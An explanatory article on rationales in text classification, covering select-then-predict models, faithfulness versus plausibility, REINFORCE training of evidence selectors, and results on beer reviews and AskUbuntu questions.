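# Rationales in text classification: learning to select evidence for a prediction, and what that evidence justifies

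## What is a rationale, and why ask a text classifier for one?

In natural language processing, a rationale is a short piece of an input text that a model selects as the evidence for its prediction. The usual example is a beer review. A reviewer on the website BeerAdvocate gave a beer five stars for its look and four for its smell, in a paragraph that covers style, taste, colour, carbonation and aroma. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted a model that would predict the five stars for appearance from this paragraph and select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its rationale. The rationale leaves out the remarks on caramel and aroma because they bear on a different rating.

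A text classifier is a program that assigns a text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative. Lei and colleagues predicted a number, the star rating, but a rationale means the same thing in either case. The program's designers collect many texts with known labels and adjust the program until its outputs match those labels, rather than writing its rules themselves. They then count how often it is right on a test set, which consists of texts they kept out of training.

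That count is an average over many texts, so a user can learn from it roughly how often the classifier errs, but not why it gave this text this label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of the held-out messages correctly. They then estimated how much each word in one message contributed to its label. The words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so a classifier could rely on such words without losing accuracy in the test.

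More recent work suggests that two models can learn from the same data and still rely on different patterns in it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied the language models BERT and RoBERTa after training both on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is correlated with the label "contradiction", but this doesn't prove that a model uses the correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore edited surface patterns out of the texts while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment classification, the same procedure found no pattern that the model exploited, so not every accurate classifier can be assumed to use shortcuts,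 though accuracy looks much the same whether it does or not.

### Masks, selectors and predictors

Suppose the input has $l$ words. A mask is a string of $l$ zeros and ones, with a one for each word that belongs to the rationale. The models at issue here have two components. The selector reads the whole text and chooses the mask. The predictor receives only the words that the selector has chosen, and makes the prediction from them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole model as

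$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x),$$

where $m_s$ is the selector, $m_p$ the predictor, and $\odot$ the operation that blanks out every word whose entry in the mask is zero. A model of this form is a select-then-predict model. Lei and colleagues call the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder".

They ask two things of a rationale, that it be short and that it suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. They do not test whether people find the selected words easy to interpret; they assume that a short selection is interpretable and work on sufficiency within that limit. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) puts the conditions into formulas and adds another. Let $X$ be the text, $R$ the rationale, $R^c$ the words left over and $Y$ the label. Sufficiency is then

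$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X).$$

Someone who has seen only the rationale should give each label the same probability as someone who has read everything. The full text passes this test trivially, so the rationale must also be compact:

$$\sum_i z_i \le s, \qquad \sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}| \le c,$$

where $z_i$ is the mask's entry for word $i$. The first sum counts the selected words and the second counts the switches between selected and unselected text. The phrase about the beer's colour has six words and two switches. Six isolated words from the middle of the review would have twelve switches, and would be much harder to read.

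The added condition is comprehensiveness, which concerns the words outside the rationale:

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $h$ is a fixed margin. The remaining words must leave the label less certain than the rationale does. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) illustrates this with a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because a reader who saw only the rest would still guess that the reviewer hated the film. The beer review is probably similar, because after the ruby red-amber colour the reviewer mentions "a relatively brilliant finish", which also describes how the beer looks.

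Sufficiency can also fail, and this is easy to overlook when the label depends on a comparison. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the premise that a shirtless man is wearing white shorts and the hypothesis that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The correct label is "neutral" because the premise leaves open what the man is doing. A rationale that contains only the words about running on the sidewalk does not support this label, because a reader would also need the premise to check that it doesn't settle whether the man is running.

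### Faithful and plausible

The formulas above relate a text to its label without referring to any model, so a phrase could satisfy all of them and still have played no part in a particular model's prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with evidence marked by people, therefore turns sufficiency and comprehensiveness into scores computed from a model's own outputs.

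The general name for this concern is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with one that looks like nonsense, which would make him suspicious.

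Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge, and simply calling a method "unfaithful" is therefore not very informative. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both of their definitions and also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

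Researchers apply a narrower standard to select-then-predict models, accepting a rationale as faithful if the selected words were provably the predictor's only input. Few other kinds of explanation come with such a guarantee, but it covers only the predictor and not the selector, which reads the entire text. The mask records which words the selector chose, but not why it chose them.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" to "rationale" because "rationale" suggests that a humanlike intention lies behind the choice of words. Wiegreffe and Marasović follow them. Work on fact-checking often uses "evidence" for the same thing, but "rationale" remains common.

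### Copied words and written sentences

All the rationales so far are extractive, meaning that every word in them comes from the input. A model can also write an explanation in its own words. Many authors call this a rationale too, but "free-text explanation" is clearer.

In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, the premise says that a white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track, the hypothesis says that the dog runs around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". An extractive rationale can mark "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." That fact makes the two words contradict each other, but the input doesn't state it, so no selection of words from the input could contain it. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) accordingly assigns free text the role of filling in common sense and missing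 knowledge.

Free text is harder to check, though. If a model marks "track" and "yard", anyone can feed those words back to the predictor and see whether the label stays the same. A fluent written explanation may have had no influence on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a system in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce a justification for the model's decision. This training makes the justifications sound right to people but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. An extractive rationale only shows where the evidence is, and the reader has to work out why those words count as evidence.

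### From annotators' marks to a model's output

The term entered text classification for a different purpose. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to get more information from the people who label training data. An annotator who has just decided that a film review is positive has already found reasons for the decision and can also mark them. One of the three highlighted the passages in 1,800 reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, averaging between eight and nine per review. The guidelines told annotators not to look for every such passage, so these early rationales were deliberately incomplete.

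The training method took each review and deleted one marked passage at a time. Each deletion produced a "contrast example", a version of the review with some of its evidence missing. The classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. Zaidan and colleagues required it to be more confident about the original review than about each contrast example:

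$$w \cdot (x_i - v_{ij})\, y_i \ge \mu,$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $x_i$ is the review, $v_{ij}$ the review without its $j$-th marked passage, $y_i$ the label (+1 or −1) and $\mu$ the required gap. In practice they let the classifier violate this constraint at a cost. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, and marks on only half of the reviews already brought it to 91.7. For three of the four annotators whom they timed, marking the evidence roughly doubled the work. For the fourth it took more than four times as long.

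Two of their side findings matter for later work. A classifier trained on the marked passages alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages cut out. The test reviews were still whole, so this is not a clean test of sufficiency, but it suggests that the passages people mark as evidence may leave out much that a classifier can use. They also found that annotators sometimes marked the same passage for opposite verdicts. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", which a hurried reader could count on either side.

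Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then built a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses passages to mark, so that the marks could help determine the right weights. In all of this work, people supplied the rationales and the classifier learned from them, without being expected to give reasons of its own.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues reversed this approach by training a model to select rationales without any human examples. Using only reviews and their star ratings, they trained it to select few words while still predicting the rating. Zaidan and colleagues wanted better accuracy, whereas Lei and colleagues wanted people to be able to check the basis for a prediction in fields such as medicine, where it can decide a patient's treatment. Their two-part design, in which one part selects words and the other predicts from them, is still in use. Dai and Goebel (2026), in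 *Learn from A Rationalist*, train a small select-then-predict model on the rationales and predictions of a more capable one, which is similar to the 2007 scheme but with a model replacing the human annotator.

### Disputing, debugging, taking advice

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three things a person might do with a rationale, and a rationale that is useful for one may be useless for another.

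A person may want a rationale in order to dispute a decision. For example, a classifier might predict whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation in a case. A lawyer could object that the model ignored an important paragraph, or accept the selected paragraphs but argue that they point to the opposite outcome. Either objection has force only if the rationale is faithful. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies two extraction methods to this task and, as its title states, legal experts disagreed with them. Their disagreement alone does not show whether the classifier decided on poor grounds or the extraction method misreported good ones. The lawyer would have a case against the decision only if the classifier's grounds were poor.

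Developers can use rationales to find the cause of a wrong prediction. A select-then-predict model may have picked the wrong words or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right ones, and the two errors need different fixes. If the newsgroup classifier had been a model of this type, a rationale consisting of "Posting" and "Host" would have shown that the selection was at fault, and its developers could have started by removing the headers from the training messages. If the model selected "the movie all comes together" from a film review and called the review negative, they would examine the predictor instead.

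The remaining use is advice, where the person does not know the right answer and wants help reaching it. She may trust the model and learn from the rationale which part of the text matters. Or she may compare the rationale with her own idea of what should matter and adjust her trust in the prediction; Jacovi and Goldberg mention a user who loses confidence on seeing that the model has selected punctuation. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a system that could work this way. One model extracts the sentences of a report that support at least one of a set of predefined variables, and a separate classifier makes the prediction. An investigator who is unsure about a death could read those few sentences before deciding how far to rely on the prediction. In one version, the classifier receives only the extracted sentences. In another,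 it also receives the full report, so the prediction may rest on text that she has not been shown. She can infer less from the extracted sentences in the second version, but she might never be told which version she is using.

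## How can a model learn to select its own evidence?

Lei and colleagues had over a million beer reviews with star ratings, but nothing in the training data marked which words justified which rating. The selector had to learn indirectly, from whether the predictor could recover the rating from the selected words. If the predictor can recover a rating from a few words, those words are probably good evidence for it, and if not, a different few might do better. Lei and colleagues therefore trained the selector by trial and error. It draws masks at random, a formula assigns each one a penalty, and training shifts the selector's probabilities towards masks with lower penalties.

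### From a review to a mask

Each word enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The selector is a recurrent neural network, which goes through a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It makes one pass forwards and one backwards, so at word $t$ it has a summary of the text up to that point and another of the text from that point on. From these it computes the probability of selecting the word:

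$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b\big).$$

Here $x$ is the review, $z_t$ is the mask's entry for word $t$, and the two $h$'s are the summaries. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To produce a mask, the selector draws a one or a zero for each word independently, using that word's probability.

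In the simpler of the two versions that Lei and colleagues tried, the tosses are independent:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x).$$

The probability of selecting "amber" still depends on the whole review, because the summaries do. But it does not depend on whether the selector picked the previous word, which makes phrases hard to select. Suppose "lovely", "amber" and "color" are adjacent and each has a probability of 0.5. On average, the selector will take all three words in one draw out of eight, none in another, and a fragment such as "lovely color" or "amber" in the other six.

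The recurrent version adds a third summary, $s_{t-1}$, which keeps track of the selections so far:

$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) = \sigma\big(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; s_{t-1}] + b\big).$$

Now the probability for "amber" can rise to 0.9 if the selector has taken "lovely" and drop to 0.1 if it hasn't. If the same holds for "color" after "amber", the selector takes the whole phrase about 40 per cent of the time, leaves it out about 40 per cent of the time, and takes part of it just 19 per cent of the time. The addition raises the number of adjustable values in the selector only from 323,000 to 358,000.

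The predictor is a separate recurrent network with its own parameters. It reads the selected words and converts its final summary into a rating between 0 and 1, where four stars out of five is 0.8. Both networks use a recurrent unit that can detect a pair of words even when other words separate them, which is useful for the predictor because its input may have gaps.

### What a selection costs

The first part of the price is the squared error of the prediction. If $\tilde{y}$ is the rating that the predictor computes from the selected words and $y$ is the rating that the reviewer gave, this is

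$$\mathcal{L}(z, x, y) = (\tilde{y} - y)^2.$$

On its own, this would not produce a rationale worth the name. As Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out, nothing in it prevents the selector from choosing the entire text, and the model would then be an ordinary text classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the mask:

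$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The two sums count selected words and switches, as in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, but here each word and each switch adds a penalty instead of counting toward a limit on the total. The selector can therefore select a longer rationale for a review whose evidence is spread out, if the extra words reduce the error by more than they increase the penalty.

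The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how much text the model will select under a given pair of penalty weights. Lei and colleagues tried values of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 for $\lambda_1$, with $\lambda_2$ at twice that, and looked for rationales of a reasonable length. At the middle value, the penalty is 0.0435 for selecting all of an average 145-word review and 0.0069 for selecting one unbroken stretch of 19 words. Their best predictor had a mean squared error of 0.0087 when it read whole reviews, so selecting everything could never reduce the error enough to offset the penalty on a typical review.

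The cost of a mask is the sum of the two parts, $\mathcal{L} + \Omega$. Since the selector draws its masks at random, training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all masks weighted by their probabilities:

$$\min_{\theta_p,\, \theta_s} \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)} \big[\mathcal{L}(z, x, y) + \Omega(z)\big],$$

where $D$ is the training data, and $\theta_p$ and $\theta_s$ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the predictor and the selector. This is an average of costs and not the cost of an average prediction. If half the masks led to a rating of 0.6 and the other half to 1.0, the average prediction would be exactly right for a true rating of 0.8, but every single mask would incur an error of 0.04. A mask has to be good enough by itself, without help from the others that the selector might have drawn.

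The made-up ten-word review "pours a lovely amber color but smells faintly of cardboard" shows how the parts trade off. The reviewer rated the appearance at 0.8. Because the text is short, the penalties must be much higher than in the real experiment, say $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.02$. Switches count only between neighbouring words, so a selection has one fewer switch if it starts at the first word or ends at the last.

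| Selected words | Prediction | Squared error | Words | Switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely amber color" | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 3 | 2 | 0.0725 |
| the full text | 0.78 | 0.0004 | 10 | 0 | 0.1004 |
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| "lovely" and "cardboard" | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 2 | 3 | 0.1700 |

The full text gives the most accurate prediction, but the penalty for its seven additional words outweighs the gain in accuracy. Selecting "lovely" and "cardboard" gives the highest total loss, even though they are only two words, because they push the prediction in opposite directions and are far apart in the text.

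Selecting nothing gives the second-lowest loss, 0.09. Without any words, the predictor can only make the same guess for every review, here 0.5, but there is no penalty. Selecting the phrase about the color adds a penalty of 0.07, so it gives a lower loss only if the squared error is below 0.02, which requires a prediction above roughly 0.66. Early in training, the predictor might return 0.6 for "lovely amber color". The loss would then be 0.11, and training would push the selector toward selecting nothing, even though the phrase is the evidence one would want.

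### Learning from sampled masks

For a ten-word review, a computer could calculate the expected cost exactly by working out the cost of each of the 1,024 possible masks. A review of 145 words has more than $10^{43}$ masks, so Lei and colleagues had to rely on a few sampled masks per review. The difficulty is how to improve the selector using only those samples.

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The program computes how a slight change in each adjustable number would change the loss, then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers it. This works for the predictor, because a small change in its numbers changes the predicted rating slightly. It fails for the selector when the loss is computed from a single drawn mask. Raising the probability of selecting "amber" from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In the rare cases where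 the mask does change, the loss jumps.

The expected cost, on the other hand, changes smoothly with the probabilities. Its derivative with respect to the selector's numbers is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_s} \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \mathrm{cost}(z) = \sum_z \mathrm{cost}(z)\, \frac{\partial p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s}.$$

Only $p$ has a derivative here, because the cost of a fixed mask does not depend on the selector. This is still a sum over all masks, and it is not an average that one could estimate from samples, since the probabilities no longer appear as weights. A rule from calculus brings them back. The derivative of a logarithm is $\partial \log p = \partial p / p$, so $\partial p = p \cdot \partial \log p$, and therefore

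$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \mathrm{cost}(z)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s}\right].$$

The last expression is an average over masks that the selector draws. The program samples a few masks, multiplies the cost of each by the derivative of the mask's log-probability, and averages the results to estimate the selector's gradient. For the predictor, it averages the ordinary derivative of the cost over the same masks. Lei and colleagues call the procedure "doubly stochastic" because it samples both the training reviews and the masks.

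The estimator is much older than rationales. In machine learning it goes back to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists two other names for it, the score function estimator and the likelihood ratio method. It applies widely because it needs only the value of the loss, but this is also its weakness, since that value doesn't show which words were responsible for it.

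In the independent version, the derivative takes a simple form. Let $a_t$ be the selector's score for word $t$ before $\sigma$ turns it into the probability $p_t$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial a_t} = z_t - p_t.$$

Suppose every word of the cardboard review currently has a probability of 0.3, and the selector draws "lovely amber color", which has the lowest loss of the four masks above. For "lovely", the sampled gradient is $0.0725 \times (1 - 0.3)$, or about 0.051. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score of "lovely" goes down, while the scores of the seven unselected words go up. The update makes the best mask less likely because its loss is still positive, and the rule lowers the probability of any sampled mask with a positive loss. It lowers the probability more when the loss is higher, so over very many samples the low-loss masks gain on the others,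 but a single sample can easily move the scores in the wrong direction.

One remedy is to subtract a fixed number from every cost, called a baseline. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. Probabilities always add up to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s}\right] = \beta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_s} \sum_z p(z \mid x) = \beta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_s} 1 = 0$$

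for any constant $\beta$. With a baseline of 0.10, a mask that costs less than 0.10 becomes more probable when the selector draws it, and a mask that costs more becomes less probable. The last two columns give the resulting change in the score of "lovely", before multiplication by the step size.

| Sampled selection | Cost minus 0.10 | The selection becomes | Change for "lovely", no baseline | Change for "lovely", baseline 0.10 |
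|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely amber color" | −0.0275 | more probable | −0.051 | +0.019 |
| the full text | +0.0004 | very slightly less probable | −0.070 | −0.0003 |
| nothing | −0.0100 | more probable | +0.027 | −0.003 |
| "lovely" and "cardboard" | +0.0700 | less probable | −0.119 | −0.049 |

The changes in the last column are smaller and closer together, so the estimate is less noisy. Suppose every mask had a loss of exactly 0.10. There would be nothing to learn, and the true gradient would be zero. Without a baseline, each sample would still change the scores at random, and these changes would cancel out only over many samples. A baseline of 0.10 would make every change exactly zero. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques only as a possible extension for more stable training, so the baseline in the example is an addition to their method.

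Even with a baseline, the estimator is still noisy. "Lovely" is good evidence for the appearance rating, but when the selector draws it together with "cardboard", its score falls by 0.049, more than twice what it gains from appearing in the best selection. This happens because the whole mask receives a single loss, which is applied to every word in it. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, traces this estimator's high variance to the exponential number of possible structures and the lack of any intermediate reward. Both are present here. The selector gets no feedback until it has decided on every word, and if each of the ten words has a probability of 0.3, it will draw exactly "lovely amber color" about once in 450 attempts.

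The predictor and selector train at the same time, so the loss for a given selection changes while the selector is learning from it. The predictor trains only on the words the selector passes to it. Selecting "lovely amber color" gives a low loss once the predictor has seen enough such phrases to rate them accurately, and it sees them only if the selector samples them.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, describe REINFORCE as generally less stable and slow to converge. They add that a strong penalty often overpowers its weak gradient, so the selector ends up choosing no words or all of them. In the cardboard review example, the selector would end up choosing no words if the predictor stayed poor for too long. Bastings and colleagues had the opposite problem, with the selector choosing every word, when they tried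 to make training adjust the penalty automatically towards a target length. They then replaced the sampled zeros and ones with variables that have usable derivatives, one of several later alternatives to REINFORCE.

### The test on beer reviews

The beer reviews came from a project with a related aim. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, wanted to find out which sentences of a review discuss which aspect of the product, and to summarise reviews by the sentences that best explain the ratings. Their BeerAdvocate collection has 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users, who rated each beer for feel, look, smell, taste and overall impression. (Lei and colleagues call the first three "palate", "appearance" and "smell" or "aroma".)

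To check their results, McAuley and colleagues needed people to label sentences by aspect, which turned out to require some knowledge of beer. They first hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but these workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Both independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

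Lei and colleagues tested their method on 994 of the labelled reviews, and their data became a standard benchmark for later methods. *SIMPLE* (2022), for example, uses 993 annotated beer reviews and the word vectors Lei and colleagues released to compare ways of estimating gradients. According to Stanford SNAP's *Web data* page, the full collection of reviews is no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request.

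Correlations between the ratings posed a problem for training. People who like the look of a beer tend to like its smell too. The average correlation between pairs of ratings is 63.5 per cent, and the correlation between taste and overall impression is 79.1 per cent. When a selector learns to predict the appearance rating from such data, training does little to favor remarks on the color over a phrase about a wonderful aroma, because the phrase would predict the rating nearly as well and the training objective does not take into account what the words mean.

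Lei and colleagues dealt with this by choosing training reviews in which the aspect ratings were less correlated. For each aspect, they fitted a simple linear model that predicted its rating from the other four. They then collected the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as one that rated a beer high for look and low for smell, and stopped when the correlation between ratings in the collection began to climb steeply. This gave between 80,000 and 90,000 reviews per aspect. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 per cent even after this selection.

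As Lei and colleagues say, nobody showed the model a rationale. But they knew that appearance, smell and palate are separate aspects and had ratings for each, so they could build training sets in which the wrong evidence would not predict the rating. A hospital with only one label per patient record could not do this. The results are therefore evidence that the method finds the right words when the training data is selected this way, but they don't show how well it works on unselected reviews.

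The table gives the precision of the selected words, along with the share of the text that each method selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% (13% selected) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Independent selector | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

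The support vector machine assigns weights to single words and pairs of adjacent words, and its "rationale" is whichever of these have the highest weights. The attention model is a neural network that computes a weight for every word in the review and uses those weights to average its internal states, so every word can affect the prediction. Its rationale is the words with the largest weights. Both versions of the selector beat the attention model on all three aspects, by 14 to 16 points on appearance and palate and by 5 to 7 on smell.

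The recurrent selector learned faster than the independent one, but their final results differed by at most 1.5 points. Both had low precision early in training and improved only after some exploration, as expected of a method that begins with random masks. Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the model and obtained similar results of 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 per cent.

Precision is a modest standard, however, because it measures only the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. A model that picked "a", "with" and "the" from a sentence about appearance would score 100 per cent. A model that picked a single word of praise and ignored three sentences of complaints could also score 100 per cent, because precision doesn't count what the model has missed. The labels also apply to whole sentences, so if an annotator had labelled the cardboard review as appearance,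 "cardboard" would count as a correct choice for appearance, and if she had labelled it as smell, "lovely amber color" would count as three mistakes. A precision of 96.3 per cent means that the selector almost always picks words from sentences about the right aspect, which is a real achievement for a model trained without marked examples. It is much weaker evidence that the selected words are the ones that justify the rating.

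Lei and colleagues tested separately whether the predictor can predict accurately from so few words. They first trained predictors on full reviews. The best had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to a typical error of just under half a star. They then trained the two-part model to predict all the ratings at once from 220,000 reviews and varied the penalties. With only a small part of the text selected, its error came close to that of the full-text predictor. When Bastings and colleagues repeated the comparison, the full text still gave the lowest error. Selecting words therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

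The accuracy figures come from a model that selects one set of words for all aspects together, while the precision figures come from separate models, each trained on a single aspect with reviews chosen for that aspect. The results complement each other, but they don't show that a model with 96 per cent precision on appearance predicts as well as one that reads the whole review.

### Finding similar questions

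Lei and colleagues' second experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum where people ask for help with the Ubuntu operating system. The task is to find earlier questions that resemble a new one. The predictor turns each question into a vector instead of outputting a rating, and training makes the vectors of similar questions point in similar directions. The training data had 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar.

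No one had marked the important parts of these questions, so Lei and colleagues could not measure the rationales' precision. Instead, they measured how well the predictor could find similar questions when it read only the rationales, assuming that better rationales lead to better retrieval. This tests sufficiency. They scored retrieval by mean average precision (MAP), which is high when the similar questions rank near the top of the list of 20 candidates. The figures below are for the test set.

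| Text that the predictor reads | Share of the words | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.1% | 60.0 |
| Body | 89.9% | 53.0 |
| Rationale, independent selector | 9.7% | 53.6 |
| Rationale, independent selector | 19.7% | 52.6 |
| Rationale, recurrent selector | 11.6% | 54.6 |
| Rationale, recurrent selector | 32.8% | 55.6 |

The titles do best by a wide margin. The person asking the question writes the title as a summary to get an answer, and Lei and colleagues treat titles as an upper limit for their model. The question bodies are about nine times as long but do worse because they contain many irrelevant details. Three of the four rationales improve on the bodies. The best gains 2.6 points but remains 4.4 points behind the titles.

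Lei and colleagues describe the result more favourably in their text, writing that the rationales reach 56.5 per cent and come close to the titles. That figure comes from the development set, the questions they used to choose the model's settings. The best rationales and the titles both scored 56.5 per cent on those questions, but the titles scored higher on the test questions.

The gains are also less uniform than in the beer experiment. Doubling the length of the independent selector's rationales made retrieval slightly worse, and one of its two runs did worse than using the full question body. The recurrent selector did better in both of its runs, perhaps because a technical problem is easier to recognise from a phrase than from scattered words. Some of the selected phrases were error messages, which are useful because two people who report the same message very likely have the same problem.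 Users seldom put these messages in a title, so the rationale can contain useful information that the title lacks.

### Which model the rationale explains

The squared error in Lei and colleagues' formula compares the prediction from the selected words with the reviewer's rating. They write that a rationale should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text, but the squared error doesn't include the prediction a model would make from the full review.

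The difference is easy to miss because a good full-text model's predictions usually agree with the true ratings. Suppose a brewery has a full-text model that predicts an appearance rating of 0.4 for the cardboard review because it has learned to rely on remarks about smell. To find out where the 0.4 comes from, the brewery trains the two-part model, which selects "lovely amber color" and predicts 0.75. That phrase is a sensible rationale for a sensible prediction, but it doesn't explain the 0.4, and it may mislead the brewery into thinking that its own model used the remark about color.

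To explain the existing model, one would have to put its prediction in the place of the true rating:

$$\big(\tilde{y}(z, x) - f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is what the full-text model predicts. With $f(x) = 0.4$, the phrase about the color would have a squared error of 0.1225 instead of 0.0025. A selection that included "cardboard" would probably be cheaper, and it would point to the actual fault. Even then, a second predictor would be imitating the first from a few words, and it might arrive at 0.4 by a different route.

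The method of Lei and colleagues therefore builds a new model, and anyone who wants its rationales has to use its predictions as well. The predictor receives only the words in the rationale. If the model predicts 0.3 for the appearance of a beer that deserved 0.8, its developers know which words the predictor received, but they can't be certain that it used those words for what they mean. The training objective rewards any choice of words that leads to the right rating, including one that works as a signal from the component that selects words to the predictor.

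Brinner and Zarrieß make the opposite choice. In their model, a single network classifies the full text and also computes a mask for each class. During training, the program blends the words outside the mask into an uninformative background and checks whether the network still assigns the result to the correct class. It uses the outcome to improve only the masks, so they have to suit a classifier that learned from complete texts. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that such rationales explain the classification instead of dictating it, and that accuracy shouldn't suffer, since the classifier loses no information. However, any word can affect the prediction, even if it is outside the mask. A user who sees the rationale "lovely amber color" cannot rule out that "cardboard", outside the mask, lowered the rating.

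## How does selecting evidence compare with other ways of making a model interpretable?

Select-then-predict models are one response to the demand for interpretability, but people mean different things by that word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent to the extent that people understand how it works. A post-hoc explanation gives other useful information about a prediction, such as a similar case or a highlighted phrase, and may leave the model's workings obscure. Humans offer only post-hoc explanations. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but the process that produced those reasons may differ from the one that produced the diagnosis.

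Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work out its prediction by hand from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third form, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. We can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but we have no such proof for deep networks.

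### Models short enough to read

The most direct way to make a model simulatable is to keep it small. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one in full. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. The answer is yes for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it is no. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

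$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f).$$

Rudin's penalty shortens the model. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Lei and colleagues' selector also balances accuracy against length, but their penalty shortens the text that the predictor reads. The predictor is still a network with many thousands of parameters.

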